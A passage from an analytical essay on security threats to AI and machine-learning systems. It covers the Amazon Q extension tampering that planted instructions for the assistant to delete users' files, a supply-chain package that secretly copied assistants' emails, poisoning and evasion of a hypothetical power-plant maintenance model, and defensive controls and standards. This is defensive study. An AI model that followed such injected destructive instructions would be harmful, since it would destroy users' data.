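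A more dangerous attempt the same year involved Amazon Q, an AI assistant for programmers. On 13 July an outsider used an access token with excessive permissions to add code to the assistant's extension for a popular code editor. The code was meant to launch the assistant with instructions to delete the user's files and online resources. Amazon included it in a public release on 17 July, discovered the problem on 23 July and had withdrawn the release by 25 July. According to Amazon, a mistake in the code stopped it from running, so it harmed no customers.

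The evidence for this attack is strong because Amazon confirmed it. But it is only partly a case of prompt injection, because the attacker changed the software itself instead of hiding instructions in something the assistant would read during its normal work, as in EchoLeak. Tighter permissions or a careful review of the code could have prevented this.

In another 2025 incident, an attacker stole email from AI assistants' users without deceiving the model. The attacker published a package that let assistants send messages through the email service Postmark. The package worked as described until it had more than 1,000 downloads a week. The attacker then released an update that secretly sent a copy of every email to the attacker's address.

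### The sceptical case

Apruzzese and colleagues argue that research on adversarial machine learning no longer reflects what attackers do. In August 2022 they searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection that then held more than 1,600 reports of AI failures, and found two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning". Apruzzese (2023) later reported finding no evidence of a real incident caused by adversarial examples. But a keyword search can miss cases, since a journalist writing about the unemployment fraud would probably have mentioned wigs rather than "evasion".

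Their stronger argument is about the effort an attack takes. Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, told other specialists that the hard part is building a tool that produces many different attacks with no obvious feature in common, not calculating an adversarial example. He also asked why his company should prioritize this threat when so many attacks of more common kinds already get past detectors.

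In a 2021 competition, contestants had to disguise ten phishing pages so that seven detectors would miss them all, without changing how the pages looked. Four teams succeeded. The winners, two experts, used only 320 queries but submitted their final solution on day 42. One person working alone needed 608 queries and finished in 12 days. A criminal who can send queries for almost nothing would probably prefer the faster, less laborious method, although researchers often judge attacks by how few queries they need.

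Real products also tend to combine a model with other checks. Before Facebook's content models examine a post for spam, other layers check for automated behaviour, fake or stolen accounts, and unusual activity. Blocked spammers usually can't tell which layer caught them, so they learn little about the model. Sending thousands of test queries in a short time would probably get them blocked for automated behaviour alone.

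More generally, one expert interviewed by Dwyer and Brough said there is no "incentive for attackers to innovate more than they need to". In 2020 the research company Gartner predicted that by 2022, 30% of cyberattacks would involve poisoned training data, stolen models or adversarial examples. Nothing in the public record comes close to that share, which also supports the sceptics.

*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats the sceptical view that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to get past network intrusion detection. It cites earlier work by Apruzzese and others for this rather than reporting a new search.

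*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) points out that an attacker could also work by trial and error, so the argument about gradients doesn't show that evasion is rare. The phishers evaded one model with even less effort. A company that defends its product only against gradient-based attacks may therefore be preparing for the less likely kind.

### What could have gone unnoticed

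The owner of a backdoored model may never suspect an attack. If the model makes a harmful mistake, the owner may attribute it to ordinary error, since all models make mistakes. Evasion can be hard to recognise for the same reason.

Many organisations probably don't look for such attacks. Grant Thornton and Manchester Metropolitan University divided the firms they interviewed into those that were unaware of their AI use and its security risks, and those that knew about the risks but lacked the expertise to assess them. They interviewed too few firms to estimate reliably how common each group is. Apruzzese and colleagues cite a larger survey from 2022 in which practitioners generally saw no reason to defend against adversarial attacks. This may be a sensible judgement about where the danger lies, but it leaves few people able to notice if the danger changes.

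Firms that find an attack may not disclose it. The evidence about phishing became public because a security company let researchers read its records. A bank or a carmaker has less reason to share such records, since customers might lose confidence in its product.

The past may also be a poor guide because AI now controls more valuable things. An attacker who fooled an image classifier in 2016 might have gained little, whereas one who hijacks an office assistant today may get a company's private files. Ten of the 18 incidents in ATLAS date from 2024 or later. Wider use of AI and more interest in reporting attacks presumably explain some of that increase. But the remark that attackers innovate only as much as they need to also implies that they will adopt harder methods once easier ones stop working or the rewards grow.

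How much the lack of reports proves depends on how likely an attack is to become public. If each attack has a probability *p* of becoming public, independently of the others, the chance of hearing about none of *n* attacks is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

The lack of reported crashes is fairly good evidence that criminals don't often use stickers to make cars run stop signs, but the lack of reported backdoors is compatible with there being none or hundreds. Investigators can see the stickers afterwards, so many of these attacks would probably become public. If half did, there would be only a 3% chance that five attacks would all stay secret. If only 1% of backdoors became public, there would be a 5% chance that about 300 would all stay secret. The 50% and 1% rates are invented, but the difference between them is realistic.

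## Which added controls help, and which are required?

The most useful added controls are those that limit the damage a wrong answer can do, because they work even if nobody notices the attack. In a power plant, they include a sensor that doesn't feed the model, a fixed limit on what the model's output can trigger, and a way to run the equipment without AI. Most official documents that recommend such measures are voluntary or still in draft. The EU AI Act is binding, but its requirements on poisoning and adversarial examples don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

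### A maintenance model in a power plant

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) gives a fictional example of a predictive-maintenance model, which estimates when a machine will need repair. Nine government agencies from seven countries issued this guidance for operators of critical infrastructure. It was written mainly by CISA and ASD's ACSC, the US and Australian cyber security agencies. In the example, an operator wants to detect generator failures 30 days in advance and aims to cut downtime by 25% and maintenance costs by 15%. The only risk the example lists is that staff replace equipment too early. An attacker might instead want the model to report a worn part as healthy.

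In this invented example, a model at a plant reads the vibration and temperature of a generator's bearings once a minute and calculates the probability of failure within 30 days. If the probability is above 50%, the model orders an inspection. It retrains each month on new readings and repair records. An attacker could falsify readings to hide a fault (evasion) or enter false repair records so that later versions of the model miss faults (poisoning). The attacker could also cause false alarms until the staff stop paying attention to them.

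### Checks on the data and the model

The plant can track its data by recording which sensor produced each reading and who entered each repair. If investigators find that someone used a contractor's account to enter 200 false records among 5,000, engineers can delete those 200 and retrain the model. Without tracking, they would have to check all 5,000. Tracking doesn't stop someone with permission to enter data from poisoning it, but it makes the damage much easier to undo. The plant has to pay for storage and may have to replace old sensors that can't identify themselves.

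The plant can also require an engineer's approval before a retrained model goes into service. The engineer compares the old and new models on 40 past failures that were never in the training data. If the old model detects 36 and the new one only 28, the engineer rejects the new one. This comparison catches poisoning that makes the model miss ordinary faults, even when an attacker gradually shifts what counts as normal from week to week. It probably won't reveal a backdoor. Approval also takes time, so after mechanics fit a different type of bearing, the old model may raise false alarms until the engineer approves its replacement.

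Tests with hostile inputs show how much an attacker would need to control. Testers take the same 40 recordings and alter the readings from one sensor to try to hide each failure. If the model detects only 15, a single compromised sensor can hide most faults, and the plant should protect or duplicate that sensor. CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend regular tests by people acting as attackers, and testing AI on separate equipment before using it in production. Attack tests need specialists who understand both attacks and generators, and a good result covers only the attacks they tried.

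Query limits are easy to set here because the plant's normal query volume is predictable. One reading a minute makes 1,440 queries a day. A limit of 1,500 leaves an attacker 60 spare queries a day, so a black-box search that needs 11,000 would take about six months. An online service with unpredictable customers couldn't set such a tight limit. But the limit does nothing against an attacker who has stolen a copy of the model or who practises on a substitute.

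### Monitoring for drift

Models can become less accurate as equipment and working conditions change, a problem engineers call drift. To detect it, CISA and ASD's ACSC suggest statistical process control, a standard factory method that raises an alarm when a value is unusually far from its average. In their example, the operator applies the method to the model's predictions.

Suppose the predicted probability of failure is normally 5%, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, and the alarm sounds at three standard deviations above or below the average. The alarm limits are then 11% and −1%. A probability can't be negative, so the alarm never sounds for a suspiciously low prediction, which an attacker would produce to hide a fault. The method can catch a burst of false warnings, but engineers must also compare the predictions with what mechanics see when they open the machine to find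 hidden faults.

Monitoring creates extra work too. If a company checks 100 generators every day and 1% of the checks raise a false alarm, it gets about 30 false alarms a month. With one real fault a month, 30 of every 31 alarms are false. Operators who see that many false alarms may ignore the real one.

### Safeguards that work without detecting the attack

An independent sensor gives staff a reading that the attacker can't reach. For example, a technician could visit every two weeks with a hand-held vibration meter that never connects to the plant's network. If a fault takes 30 days to develop, the technician will take at least two readings before the generator fails. A second sensor on the plant's network would cost less to run, but an attacker who controls the network could falsify the readings from both sensors. The technician's time is the main cost, and the technician could still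 miss a fault that develops within a few days.

A one-way connection protects the generator's controls. The plant sends data out to the model, which runs on the company's office network, and nothing comes back. An attacker who takes over the model's computer can't use that connection to reach the generator, though false recommendations can still mislead the staff. The restriction rules out some products, because the AI now built into certain industrial devices may need an internet connection.

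Hard limits restrict what the model's output can trigger. The plant could let the model bring an inspection forward but never postpone one beyond the manufacturer's maximum interval. Even if an attacker hides a fault, mechanics will inspect the generator no later than on a fixed schedule. To limit the cost of false alarms, the plant could let the model order two inspections a month and require a person to approve any more. At £20,000 per inspection, the most an attacker could waste without also fooling a person is £40,000 a month.

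These limits reduce the model's benefit. Predictive maintenance saves money partly by skipping inspections that healthy machines don't need, and the plant would have to give up some of those savings. An operator who has promised 15% lower maintenance costs may be reluctant to do so.

The plant also needs a fallback that doesn't use AI. In this example, it returns to a fixed inspection schedule, while a conventional switch shuts the generator down if vibration exceeds a set level. The switch works whether or not anyone has noticed an attack. The fixed schedule helps once staff stop trusting the model, or if an attacker disables it. However, CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the skills to work without it, so they have to keep practising those skills. The plant also has to be able to turn the AI off, and the agencies advise operators to negotiate that right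 with suppliers.

For this plant, the limit on postponing inspections and the shutdown switch should probably come first, since both work against any attack on the model and neither needs an AI specialist. They suit a machine that wears out over weeks, but a car at full speed can't wait for a technician. When AI controls equipment directly, a problem can get worse before an operator notices, so CISA and ASD's ACSC want people or safety thresholds to be able to interrupt such systems. They also say language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology.

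### NIST's unfinished guidance

US federal agencies have to use a catalogue of security controls called SP 800-53, which NIST maintains. NIST is now writing overlays for AI, supplements that explain which controls to choose for a certain kind of system and how to apply them. In January 2026 it released an outline of the overlay for predictive AI (NIST, 2026), which covers two use cases, predictive maintenance and screening job applicants.

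The outline works through 11 example controls. NIST keeps their wording and only adds advice on how to apply them to AI. Five are already in the standard set for systems of moderate importance. The six that aren't include analysing how attackers might target the model and setting quality standards that it must meet before use. This partly supports the UK review's claim that standard controls often leave out attacks on AI. The catalogue already has relevant controls, but an organisation that uses only the standard set would miss many of them.

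NIST proposes 48 more controls for the overlay, including data provenance, limits on outputs and fail-safe procedures, so the final version may resemble the measures in the power-plant example. NIST leaves each organisation to set its own quality standards, so a plant could require its model to detect 90% of past failures or only 50%.

NIST planned to publish a draft for public comment by the end of June 2026 and final versions in 2027. In early December 2026, however, its project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, still offered only the January outline. The page was renamed because an executive order now requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". NIST says organisations will be free to adopt as many or as few of the suggestions as they like.

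NIST's Cyber AI Profile is broader. It applies the agency's general Cybersecurity Framework to the security of AI systems, attacks that use AI, and defences that use it. Inside Privacy's *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* gives power grids that use AI to balance loads as an example. Comments on the preliminary draft closed on 30 January 2026, and NIST planned a fuller draft for later that year. In mid-November, NIST's *Cyber SI Profile* page still gave the project's status as "Reviewing Comments".

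The profile will be voluntary, but KPMG's *NIST Draft Cybersecurity Framework for AI* (2026) suggests that regulators may use the profile to judge whether a company took reasonable care. KPMG has an interest in this view because it sells advice on such matters, but voluntary guidance does sometimes become a benchmark.

### The UK code and the European standard

The UK government published a voluntary Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI in January 2025. In April, the European standards body ETSI (2025) issued a technical specification with 13 principles, divided into 72 items that an organisation can track. In December, ETSI adopted an updated version, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), as a full European Standard. The standard builds on the UK code and earlier guidelines from the UK and US cyber security agencies, according to techUK's *ETSI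 sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*.

The 13 principles in the ETSI standard run from design to the disposal of old data and models, and cover threat assessment, supply chains, documentation, testing and monitoring. One of them calls for "appropriate testing and evaluation", which leaves room for judgement about how much is enough. A separate ETSI document explains how to assess whether a system meets the standard.

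National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt the standard and withdraw any that conflicted with it. Adoption doesn't make the standard law, so a company has to follow it only if it claims to comply or if a contract or regulation requires it. The Estonian standards body's entry, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EVS, 2025), lists no EU directive or regulation connected with the standard, so a company apparently can't use it as automatic proof that it complies with the AI Act.

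### The guidance on operational technology

The joint guidance from December 2025 fits the power plant most closely and is the only one of these documents written for industrial equipment. CISA and ASD's ACSC note that current AI standards are mostly designed for office IT. But the guidance is voluntary, and operators choose their own thresholds for switching back to equipment without AI. The generator example has numerical targets for cost and performance but none for resistance to attack.

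Several companies that sell security products contributed to the guidance, including Cisco, Darktrace and Palo Alto Networks. That may have encouraged its emphasis on monitoring. However, the guidance also advises operators to consider established technology before buying AI, which does little to promote AI products.

### The EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU AI Act (2024) requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cyber security. It requires measures, "where appropriate", against data poisoning, tampering with pre-trained components, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality. It mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to make a system more robust. The duty falls on the provider, usually the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name. Providers must state the system's accuracy in its instructions, but Article 15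 sets no minimum for accuracy or resistance to attack.

The maintenance model might count as high-risk, because the Act's list of high-risk uses includes safety components in the supply of electricity. It is more likely to count if it can keep a generator running despite a warning, and may not if it only brings inspections forward. The Act leaves cars to the EU's vehicle-approval rules, so Article 15 largely doesn't apply to them, and the Act doesn't directly require carmakers to protect sign recognition against stickers.

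The high-risk duties start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as electricity supply, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval under certain EU laws. They were originally due to start in August 2026 and August 2027 respectively, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that took effect in July 2026, delayed them.

| Document | Status in December 2026 | Who is bound | What they must show | Test or threshold |
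|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST overlay for predictive AI | Outline only | Nobody | Nothing | Organisations set their own quality standards |
| NIST Cyber AI Profile | Preliminary draft | Nobody | Nothing | Sets priorities, not a pass mark |
| UK code and ETSI standard | Published | Only those who claim or agree to comply | Threat assessment, documentation, testing and monitoring | "Appropriate" testing |
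| Joint guidance on operational technology | Published | Nobody | Nothing | Operators set their own thresholds |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Law, but duties postponed | Providers of high-risk systems in the EU | Appropriate accuracy, robustness and cyber security | No minimum level |

### Evidence of adoption and effect

There appear to be no public figures on how many organisations follow the UK code, the ETSI standard or the joint guidance. The World Economic Forum's survey on assessing AI tools doesn't provide these figures.

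There is also little evidence that these measures work. Neither the NIST outline nor the joint guidance cites a trial in which plants with these measures suffered fewer successful attacks than plants without them. Such a trial would be hard to run on real attacks, since none of the incidents in MITRE's catalogue involved a factory. Researchers could instead stage attacks on test equipment, once with each measure switched on and once with it off.

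The best available evidence comes from products that happened to have several layers of protection, such as the phishing detector and the commercial cars described earlier. These cases support the general idea of surrounding a model with other checks, but they don't show how well this would work in a power plant.

### When should governments act?

The two UK studies point towards different policies. Dwyer and Brough conclude from their interviews that governments should concentrate on technologies close to deployment, because most of the security effects only become clear then. They suggest a long-term task force with members from industry, government and several academic disciplines. One participant complained that "we shoot ourselves in the foot by considering emerging technologies individually". Dwyer and Brough also recommend a return to basics such as secure design and strong authentication,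 and public funding for research on defences that use AI.

The experts' difficulty with forecasting is a reason to wait. One doubted that anyone could have foreseen what ChatGPT would mean for security. But Dwyer and Brough acknowledge that cyber security specialists aren't the best source of forecasts about other technologies. Scientists who work on neural implants or quantum sensors might have foreseen more.

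The literature review for the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology found little or no security research on several technology pairings, which is another reason to start early. Crowell & Moring's client summary of the review, *DSIT's Latest Findings on AI, Other Emerging Technologies and Cyber Security* (2025), warns that early adopters may face unknown risks because of this gap. Waiting can also be expensive. Operators of older plant controllers, for example, have had to add protection to equipment already in use.

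Research on a neglected pairing could be wasted if the product never appears or differs from what the researchers expected. In the road tests, sticker attacks that worked on academic models mostly failed on real cars, which shows how much the details matter. Researchers studying a brain-controlled drone swarm today would have to guess at nearly all of those details.

A reasonable compromise is to fund early research on the learned components that many pairings share, such as models that decode brain signals, and to test whole systems once a working prototype exists. Implants and other devices that are hard to replace deserve attention sooner, while designers can still add a dose limit or a manual override. Adding a safeguard to an implant later may require surgery, whereas a plant operator can fit a shutdown switch to a generator that is already installed.
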